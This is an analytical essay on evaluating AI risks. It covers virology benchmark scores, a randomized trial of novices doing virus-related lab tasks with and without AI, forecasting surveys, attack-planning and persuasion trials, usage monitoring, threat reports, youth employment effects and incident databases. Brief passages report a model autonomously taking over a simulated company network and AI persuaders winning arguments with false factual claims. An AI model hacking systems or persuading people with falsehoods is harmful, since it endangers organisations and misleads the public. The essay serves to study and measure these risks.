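Concern about AI and biology grew when models began to outscore scientists. The Virology Capabilities Test, built by the non-profit SecureBio, measures how well people or models can work out why a laboratory experiment has gone wrong and how to fix it. About three dozen leading experts took parts of it and averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. METR (2026) reports that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. Later models scored between 55% and 61%, about as high as teams of top virologists.

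These scores measure knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and doesn't measure whether someone could carry out an attack from start to finish. The Beam results cover only the questions without images, so they aren't directly comparable with scores on the whole test.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (July 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent didn't expect models to match such a team until after 2030, but the researchers found that models had already done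 so.

The experts were more hopeful about prevention. If AI companies adopted safeguards and the law required screening of orders for genetic material, their estimate fell to 0.4%, removing 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI had added. Because that estimate assumes both measures, it doesn't show which does more. Screening might be more reliable, since it still works when an attacker strips the safeguards from an open-weight model.

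This doesn't show that the annual risk is now 1.5%, because the experts gave that figure for several abilities together and the test covers only one. They also had to guess how much a model with a high score would help someone in a laboratory, and there was already some reason to think that people would get less out of a model than its score suggests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared experts, novices with and without AI, and models working alone, all on computer-based tasks. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times. That is more than the experts' 22%, but only about half of what the latest models score alone.

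### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. Their non-profit, Active Site, recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Everyone got four hours of training in how to use AI. Active Site then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

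Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They also had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

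The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know who had used AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
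| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

After the laboratory work ended, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the figure they had set in advance, because participants had received too little DNA to reach the original one. They did this before finding out who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new figure to favour either group.

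### What nine successes can show

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group succeeded at the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

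The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean about 12% of the AI group succeeding. They had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would mean about 17% succeeding. So even if AI had nearly doubled the share of novices who could do all three tasks, the trial would probably have missed it. They would have needed more than 300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size.

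Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate for the core sequence is similar, at 1.3 times. The pooled result is some evidence against a very large effect, but the researchers added this analysis after seeing the results, and the interval includes the possibility of no benefit.

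The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture. Among participants who attended almost every session, 80% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded (p = 0.025). When everyone was included, the difference was just short of statistically significant (p = 0.059). The comparison that includes everyone is more reliable, because the people who dropped out may differ between the two groups.

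The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps aren't independent. Someone who never starts a task counts as failing every step in it, so a few early dropouts can lower their group's results on all of that task's steps. Overall, the results suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help, but it's unclear from the trial whether that was enough for more people to complete the whole sequence.

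### Was the barrier skill or bad advice?

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skills that text can't teach. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. By the end, people with AI thought it less helpful than they had in the second week, while people without it had become more convinced that it would have helped.

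*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports signs of another cause, found when SecureBio and RAND went back through the chat logs and notebooks. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set, which takes only a computer. In the original analysis, only 12 of the 56 people in the AI group who had requested the right materials completed the task (21%), which made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

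But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces as well as right ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 people who requested anything used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. The models had often given wrong advice. Newer models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they cope better with badly worded questions.

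Forecasts depend heavily on which explanation is right. If practical skill was the barrier, better models will add little, but if bad advice was, the next trial could find much more uplift. The 41% probably makes practical skill look like less of a barrier than it was, because people who worked out the right combination may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Only a new trial can show how much difference better advice makes, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. The 5.2% is a result for novices using the AI of summer 2025, so it shouldn't reassure anyone about current systems.

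### Forecasts made before the result

The trial is unusual because forecasters said in advance what they expected and how different results would change their estimates of the risk. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people for the Forecasting Research Institute. The table shows the median predictions for the three core tasks.

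| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, although the groups are too small for a firm ranking. The virologists did better at estimating how much AI helps. Their two medians imply that AI makes success about 1.3 times as likely, close to the trial's pooled estimate, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI doubles the chance. The virologists may have misjudged how hard the work is for beginners more than they misjudged what AI adds.

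Before the trial's results came out, the median forecaster put the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage at 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median was 0.2%. If every such outbreak killed 100,000 people, the drop would mean 100 fewer expected deaths that year.

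Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial in 2026. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, the forecasters' median estimate would be 0.7%. They thought such a result unlikely. After seeing the 2025 results, they expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

Collecting these estimates in advance lets a funder judge what a trial might be worth before paying for it, and prevents forecasters from claiming afterwards that they had expected the result. The estimates also show how much of the risk depends on the step that the trial measures. A fivefold uplift would only about double the estimated risk, partly because the forecast includes laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, which don't depend on what novices can do.

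The method also has limits. In the ministry's choice between two programmes, the estimate had to be wrong by a factor of four to change the decision, and neither the real result nor the imaginary fivefold uplift changes it that much. Before the trial, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference that no result about novices could account for. Their estimates were much closer together in the second survey, but by then they had also seen one another's forecasts, so the change can't all be attributed to the trial.

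The two forecasting studies suggest caution in using tests to estimate risk. In the earlier study, forecasters expected AI to reach high scores on the virology test later than it did. In the later one, they overestimated how much AI would help novices. Someone who had seen only the test scores would probably have overestimated the danger from novices in 2025.

### Trials of attack planning, persuasion and hacking

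A trial can cover more of a risk pathway if participants only write plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. People with little training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, from getting materials to avoiding capture. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

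The trial found uplift that met the researchers' criteria only for radiological attacks, although in other areas AI sometimes gave advice that graders rated as good as an expert's. Both findings can be true, because expert advice adds little if people can find the same information with a search engine. The trial also measured how much AI improved an existing plan, by having some people revise theirs with AI on a second day. No group revised its plan without AI, so some of any improvement could come from having another day to think. Even a plan that a panel rates highly may fail in practice.

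Persuasion is much easier to study, because researchers want to measure the conversation itself. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a person who tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

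AI moved opinions by about 14 points more than the unrelated chat did. Elite debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000, moved them by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

The AI's speed seems to explain most of its advantage. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true, and people were bad at noticing the false ones. Limiting how much an AI account can send might therefore reduce the risk, though the experiments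 didn't test this on a real platform.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, usually about ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A single conversation is therefore more worrying the day before an election than a year before, and repeated conversations could matter more than either. The participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes talking to a stranger, which few voters would do. The experiments are good evidence that AI can persuade people, but how much political harm it does depends on how many people it reaches.

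For cyberattacks, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) combined automated tests with studies involving experts. Such studies can measure uplift only if they include a randomly chosen group without AI. Trials may matter less here than in biology. GPT-6 Astra took over a simulated company network by itself, so an attacker's own skill may soon make little difference. A more useful trial might give AI to some security teams and not others, to see whether it helps defenders as much as attackers.

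### Cost, speed and safety

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million (roughly £1.4 million), according to one of the people who ran it, in METR's account. That is about 2% of what Britain is spending on countermeasures against pathogens. The Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another biology test, $2.9 million, so a trial isn't much more expensive than a good test. Skilled staff are harder to find than money, and the trial needed four people for over a year.

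Trials are too slow to guide each release. Four new leading models came out while this one was running. METR proposes a trial about every six months, alongside quick tests of every model, so that researchers can check whether the tests still predict what people can do. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there. But this plan depends on companies being able to tighten their safeguards if a trial reveals a danger. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a trial would have to come before its release.

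Trials with novices can't show how much AI helps trained scientists, who already have most of the necessary skills and may need only a little help. The next trials should include these scientists, although they are harder to recruit than students. Success is also harder to define when a team is designing something new than when it follows a known procedure.

Researchers can't let participants build a real weapon. The Active Site trial, which an ethics board and a biosafety committee approved, kept the tasks separate and used a virus that doesn't cause disease. These precautions made the trial safe but less like an attack. The virus was easier to make than influenza, and participants didn't have to obtain materials in secret or combine the steps. They also had only 156 hours, while a real attacker could keep trying for months. Some of these differences made the trial easier than an attack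 and others made it harder, so the success rates are weak evidence of how many people could complete a real attack. The difference between the groups is more useful, though it too might change with more time.

Publishing the results also carries a risk. Other scientists need the details to check a trial, but an attacker could use them to learn which steps AI is good at. RAND left the attack plans out of its report. Active Site asked outside advisers to judge whether publication was safe, but they included a representative from each of two of its funders, one of which is an industry body for AI companies. A government that pays for such trials could publish the methods and success rates, and let independent reviewers with security clearance see the rest.

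### Harms that nobody can randomise

Some risks have no comparison group. Researchers can't give half the world's governments advanced AI to see whether power becomes more concentrated, or compare a world where developers race with one where they don't. They can sometimes test part of how the harm would happen, such as whether officials notice when an AI adviser misleads them.

Trials can only partly test whether AI causes job losses. A firm can give AI to some of its staff and measure how much more they produce, but the people who lose work may be at a competitor that isn't in the trial. Trials are better at testing overreliance, because researchers can give some students AI for a term, then take it away and test everyone's skills.

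Trials are also poor at detecting rare harms, such as the earlier example that affects one user in a million each week. If a trial gave AI to 1,000 people for a year, the expected number of cases would be 1,000 × 52 / 1,000,000, or about 0.05, so the trial would almost certainly find none. Only records of how very large numbers of people use AI could reveal such a harm.

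## What can monitoring of AI in use reveal?

Deployment monitoring means systematically observing AI systems after their release. It has three layers: how people use the systems, how the systems behave, and what happens to people and institutions as a result. Some harms are too rare for a trial to detect, but a company with hundreds of millions of users may have many cases in its records. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

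AI companies hold most of the data on how AI is used and how it behaves, while employers, hospitals and statistical agencies hold most of the data on its effects. For example, a company may know how many people ask its model for medical advice, and a hospital knows which patients got worse, but neither knows how many got worse after following the model's advice. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should help link the two kinds of data, because companies have little incentive to share theirs and outside researchers rarely get access.

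### How to study conversations without reading them

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic summarises conversations with its Claude models without having staff read them. The system has five steps:

1. A model notes a few facts about each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each topic into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups conversations with similar numbers.
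3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
4. Software arranges the thousands of groups under broader headings.
5. Analysts explore the groups on a map, which they can colour by, for example, how often Claude refused a request.

Before analysts see anything, the system drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes summaries that still contain private information. Anthropic counts a detail as private even if it identifies only a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

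Tamkin and colleagues tested the system's accuracy on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final summaries contained private information. But if each summary covered at least 50 conversations, there were at most 100 summaries, and finding no leaks in 100 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a mathematical guarantee of privacy is hard to give for free text, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone could extract private information from summaries like these.

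The minimum group size protects users, but it also hides rare uses. If one person asks Claude for help with a pathogen, the request won't be part of a group large enough to keep. Companies need separate filters to find such people, and a published summary of common uses is no evidence that there aren't any.

The original study also left out business customers. Anthropic now publishes a regular Economic Index, which uses the same kind of analysis to track what work people do with Claude. Recent editions include companies that connect Claude to their own software. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) says the company previously couldn't see Claude's impact outside users' sessions. In April 2026, Anthropic began surveying users about how AI is changing their work.

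### What counts as emotional reliance?

Researchers used automated tools to sort messages from 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations by purpose, without reading the conversations themselves, according to BGR's *What Do People Use ChatGPT For?*. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages and wanted the model to do something in 40%. The remaining 11% were in the third category, "expressing", which is the closest of the three to emotional use.

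*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues) describes self-expression as a relatively small share of use, at 11% of messages. But at 2.5 billion messages a day, that is 275 million. Neither figure measures emotional reliance, because neither shows how many people sent the messages. The 11% could mean that every user sends one such message in nine or, much more worryingly, that 11% of users send nothing else.

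The way researchers sample messages also affects the results. Suppose one conversation has a single message about a recipe, and another has 99 messages about loneliness. If researchers pick a conversation at random and then a message from it, half their sample will be about loneliness. If they pick from all 100 messages, 99% will be. OpenAI used the first method in the original study and the second in its later public data, and says some of the reported shares changed as a result.

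The later data also leave out people who say they are under 18, users who opted out of model training, and deleted conversations. The excluded teenagers may include some of the users at greatest risk, such as those who talk to a chatbot every night. The 272 experts ranked overreliance much higher among their concerns than in their severity ratings. To find out how serious it is, researchers would need to follow the same users for months, with their consent, and track their sleep, friendships and mental health as well as their messages.

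### Rare behaviour in ordinary use

Real conversations can also show how a model behaves when nothing suggests it is being tested, and can reveal behaviour too rare for a test to catch. If a model did something harmful in one session in 100,000, a million sessions would contain about ten cases, although someone would still have to recognise them.

Anthropic (2026) measures behaviour by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts, including how much autonomy the user gave the model and how successful the model was. A model may score its own work too highly, so people should check some of its answers. Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to find harmless requests that Anthropic's safety filters had flagged and harmful ones that they had missed. For AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, Stein and colleagues recommend analysing records of the agents' actions and linking them to reports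 of harm.

### Why threat reports don't give a rate

AI companies publish threat reports describing people or groups they have caught misusing their models. Stein and colleagues cite two such reports that OpenAI published in 2024, one on covert influence operations and one on groups linked to governments. Anthropic's staff used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, and then banned the accounts. This kind of coordinated misuse may not show up in any single conversation.

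A threat report covers only the cases that a company detected and chose to publish:

published cases = real cases × share detected × share of those published

If a company publishes 100 cases of misuse one year and 200 the next, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have gone from detecting 10% of cases to detecting 20%. It's also often unclear what counts as a case, since a network of 500 accounts could be counted as one case or 500. The count also doesn't show how common misuse is, because it isn't divided by the total amount of use.

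A company could estimate how often its AI is misused by checking a random sample of conversations. If it found misuse in 20 out of 100,000, the rate would be about 20 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 31. If it found none, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000, which would be 3,000 cases a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Random checks are therefore useful for measuring common misuse, such as spam, but can't rule out a few very dangerous users.

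Another approach is to estimate the total number of abusive accounts by comparing two methods of detection. Suppose a filter finds 60 abusive accounts and a separate investigation finds 50, with 30 on both lists. The investigation found half of the filter's accounts, so it probably found about half of all abusive accounts, which would put the total at about 100. This works only if the two methods are independent. Skilled attackers may avoid both, in which case the estimate is too low.

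Stein and colleagues suggest that governments collect figures on how many requests companies refuse and how many accounts they close. They warn that this could encourage companies to look less hard for misuse, since a company that detects misuse well would appear to have a bigger problem. A government could reduce this incentive by also asking how many conversations each company checked and how it chose them.

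### Has AI taken jobs from young workers?

To measure effects on society, researchers need data from outside AI companies. For effects on jobs, they can use payroll records, which show who works where each month. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could help with, and divided them into five groups.

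Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 81% (0.89 / 1.10) of what it would have been if it had kept pace with the others, which is the 19% gap in the study's headline. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

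Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline. The 19% is therefore not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6%. In exposed occupations, firms were hiring fewer young workers, but the young workers already there weren't leaving or losing their jobs more often.

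Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. To judge whether it did, researchers can look at comparison groups, timing and dose.

#### Comparison groups

Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, so a slump affecting everyone in those occupations can't explain it. The decline is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks. Employment of young people shows no similar decline in occupations where people mostly use Claude to support their own work.

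But exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences, and the table compares their adjusted estimates of growth in young workers' employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The estimates come from firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Difference in growth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
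| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education halves the estimate, which has two possible explanations. The pandemic may have disrupted the education of young graduates and made them less attractive to employers, in which case the larger estimate includes an effect that AI didn't cause. Or AI may be especially good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

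The gap may also be partly specific to ADP's customers, which tend to be larger than the average firm. From 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll sample but 2 points in a large national survey, with an interval from −5.5 to +1.1 for the survey.

#### Timing

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations, relative to other occupations, rose by about 13 points during the early pandemic and has since fallen by about 30. The fall began before ChatGPT came out. The first 13 points of it may be the end of a boom, but that leaves 17 points to explain. The decline also continued long after interest rates had peaked, which makes a temporary slump a less likely explanation.

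Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, offer another explanation. When people work from home, it's harder to supervise and train beginners, so firms may prefer experienced staff. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't have caused the early part of the decline.

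Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Occupations suited to remote work are mostly the same ones that AI can affect, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean identical rankings). Analysed separately, each factor predicted a similar fall in the share of new hires who were junior. When the researchers included both factors, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. A study by the economist Joshua Mask, described in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026), similarly found lower pay among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI.

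Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on their own payroll data, and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts. They also defined junior workers by the seniority of their role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age.

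The two explanations may be partly linked. Some research finds that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If remote work made it easier to hand junior tasks to AI, adjusting for remote work would hide some of AI's effect.

#### Dose

If AI is responsible, firms that use more of it should cut junior hiring more. Exposure scores describe what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a particular firm uses it. For this reason, Lambert and Schindler checked actual remote work. They found that firms and regions whose job adverts offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer junior workers, even compared with others with a similar mix of occupations.

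The main official source on AI use is a fortnightly American survey of firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of firms, and 37% of those with at least 250 employees, used AI in the period ending 3 May 2026. The survey can't show a continuous trend because in November 2025 the bureau stopped asking about AI used to produce goods or services and began asking about AI used in any business function.

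The result also depends on whom researchers ask and how they count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32% of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Some of them may use it without their employer's knowledge.

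These figures allow a rough check on the 19% gap. If AI caused all of it, and only at firms that use AI, the average gap at those firms would have to be about 59% (0.19 / 0.32), which seems very high. But among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 60% to 70% of workers are at firms that use AI. If the share is similar for exposed occupations in the ADP sample, the gap at those firms would need to be about 29%, which is more plausible. Firms that don't use AI might also stop hiring because they expect to use it soon.

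Statistical agencies could test this properly by linking each firm's answers about AI to its payroll. Researchers could then compare firms that adopt AI early with similar firms that adopt it later, and check whether hiring changes after adoption and whether it changes most where staff use AI most. This would be less reliable than a trial, because firms already planning to cut staff may be keener to adopt AI. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official employment records in Denmark. They found little effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, as Lambert and Schindler note, but this is weak evidence about the effects of the more capable systems released since.

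What governments should do depends on the cause. Lambert and Schindler argue that firms can fix a problem caused by remote work through better training and management, while one caused by AI would need more dramatic policies. Helping young people into a first job is worth considering in either case. A tax on AI would be hard to justify based on the 19% figure alone.

### What should governments collect?

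*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone, 2021) proposed that governments track where organisations deploy AI, what economic tasks it performs and what harm it causes. Stein and colleagues turned this idea into a list of data that governments could request. Much of it would come from application developers and from model hosts, the companies that run models on their servers.

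| Data | Who has it | What it could show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total use | Model hosts | How fast AI is spreading | Too coarse to show much else |
| Use by industry | Model hosts | Overreliance on AI, or on one supplier, in critical sectors | Reveals business opportunities to competitors |
| Purpose, such as therapy or screening CVs | Application developers | Which uses regulators should examine first | Reveals business opportunities to competitors |
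| Access to tools, such as a web browser | Application developers | How far AI could act on its own | May reveal trade secrets |
| Chat logs that users agree to share | Application developers | Overreliance and failed safeguards | Privacy, and volunteers may not be typical users |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | AI companies | Scale of misuse | Companies may look less hard for misuse |

Governments could start with voluntary agreements, which are quick but may attract mainly the companies with the least to hide. Stein and colleagues point to two British examples to follow: payment companies already send aggregated data to the Office for National Statistics, and a 2017 law lets the office require businesses to answer surveys. *AI Model Registries* (2024) suggests starting with an official register of AI models, because governments may struggle to monitor use directly at this stage.

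Since November 2025 the Census Bureau has asked firms whether they use AI in each of 15 business functions, how they have changed training and workflows, and, if they don't use AI, why not. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI* calls for much more detailed data on AI at work, so that researchers can separate AI's effects from those of remote work. But only AI companies' own records can show a government what people ask AI systems to do.

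How often governments should collect the data depends on what they want to compare it with. Payroll records are monthly, so monthly figures on AI use by occupation and region would let researchers see whether AI use or payrolls changed first. Occasional snapshots aren't enough for this. For its March 2026 report on the economy, for example, Anthropic sampled Claude conversations from only about a week in February, a period in which it also released a new model.

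Different users of the data also need different levels of detail. Governments could publish totals and let approved researchers analyse detailed records on a secure system that releases only group results. The ChatGPT study used a system like this, with a minimum group size of 100 users. Details of how criminals got round a safeguard should go to other companies and security agencies rather than be published, since other criminals could copy them. But Stein and colleagues warn that when a regulator promises companies complete secrecy, commercial interests can conflict with public safety. A government could reduce this problem by publishing a list of what it collects, even where it can't publish the data.

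### What the companies' data leave out

AI companies decide most of what the public learns about how people use their models. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that companies face competitive pressure not to release usage data, even when releasing it would be in the public interest. OpenAI now publishes usage data every quarter, and says that policymakers otherwise lack consistent figures and public debate can depend on isolated anecdotes. The data are useful, but OpenAI chooses the categories and could stop publishing a figure that became embarrassing. Company data would be more convincing if companies committed in advance to a fixed set of figures and let an outside auditor check them against the original records.

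Companies are right that some data are commercially sensitive. A company that learned its rival's customers were mostly law firms could design a product to win them over. This is a good reason to delay publication or combine figures from several companies, but a weaker reason to keep the data from a government. Privacy is a better objection to sharing conversations, though most of the data on Stein and colleagues' list are totals that don't identify anyone.

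Open-weight models are harder to monitor. A cloud company that runs one for customers has records of its use, but anyone with suitable hardware can run one at home, where nobody else will see what they ask. People who want to avoid detection have the most reason to do this, so a fall in detected misuse on ChatGPT or Claude could mean that criminals have moved to open-weight models. Governments can estimate some of this unmonitored misuse by counting its results, such as scam victims or fake websites, but they may not be able to tell which model the criminals used.

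### Which risks can monitoring inform?

Monitoring works best for harms that are common, leave records and develop over months or years. It should provide good evidence about job losses, overreliance, spam and unequal access to AI. It could also detect discrimination that tests of single companies would miss. If many employers used the same few AI systems to screen CVs, one system's bias could shut the same people out of jobs across an industry. Data on total use would help researchers estimate AI's environmental impact if companies also reported how much energy each use takes.

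Monitoring can only partly reveal whether AI is centralising power. Data on use by industry and region could show that hospitals, banks and ministries increasingly depend on one company, but wouldn't show what that company or a government does with AI in secret. Records of public products also leave out the models that AI companies use only internally, which may be more capable than anything they have released. People worried about losing control of AI would want to monitor those models first.

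Monitoring is weakest for disasters that could happen only once. If a company finds no conversations this year about building a pathogen, there may be nobody planning an attack, or the planners may be using an open-weight model or hiding their purpose in ordinary questions about biology. The company's records would look much the same in all three cases.

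## What do incident reports show, and what do they miss?

Incident reports describe harms and near misses, whereas a company's usage records show what people ask AI systems to do. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is one in which it could have but did not. These reports are good evidence that a kind of harm happens, but much weaker evidence of how often, because most events never reach a public record and the share that does varies by risk.

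### From an event to a record

Suppose a scammer clones a woman's voice and persuades her father to send money. For the case to reach a public database, the father has to notice the fraud, realise that the voice was artificial and tell someone. A journalist then has to write about it, and a database editor has to find the article. Suppose 80% of victims notice the fraud, half of those recognise the fake voice, a quarter of those get their story into the news, and editors find 40% of the stories. The database will then contain 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 4% of the cases. Someone whose job application is rejected by a biased model may never learn that a model was involved, and so may have no reason to report it.

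Editors then decide whether the event qualifies. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to look for a specific event and ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI system. A court filing with AI-invented citations counts, but a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't. Editors add later articles and lawsuits about an event to its existing record, so that a much-discussed case isn't counted many times. They don't independently verify every allegation.

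Someone also has to classify the harm, and even experts disagree about how serious an incident was. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers read the same reports of ten incidents and rated ten types of harm for each. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. That makes automatic classification practical, but the reviewers' agreement was low enough to be an easy standard to meet, and ten incidents are too few to rank the models.

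### Three collections and their counts

Anyone can look up AI incidents in three public sources. Human editors at the AI Incident Database review public submissions and also search for cases themselves. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news automatically. The MIT tracker uses language models to classify the incidents in the AI Incident Database rather than collecting its own.

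| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public submissions and editors' searches | News articles | The AI Incident Database |
| What counts | A specific event in which AI contributed to harm or nearly did | Actual harm ("incidents") and plausible future harm ("hazards") | Same as the AI Incident Database |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models | Language models, with human spot checks |
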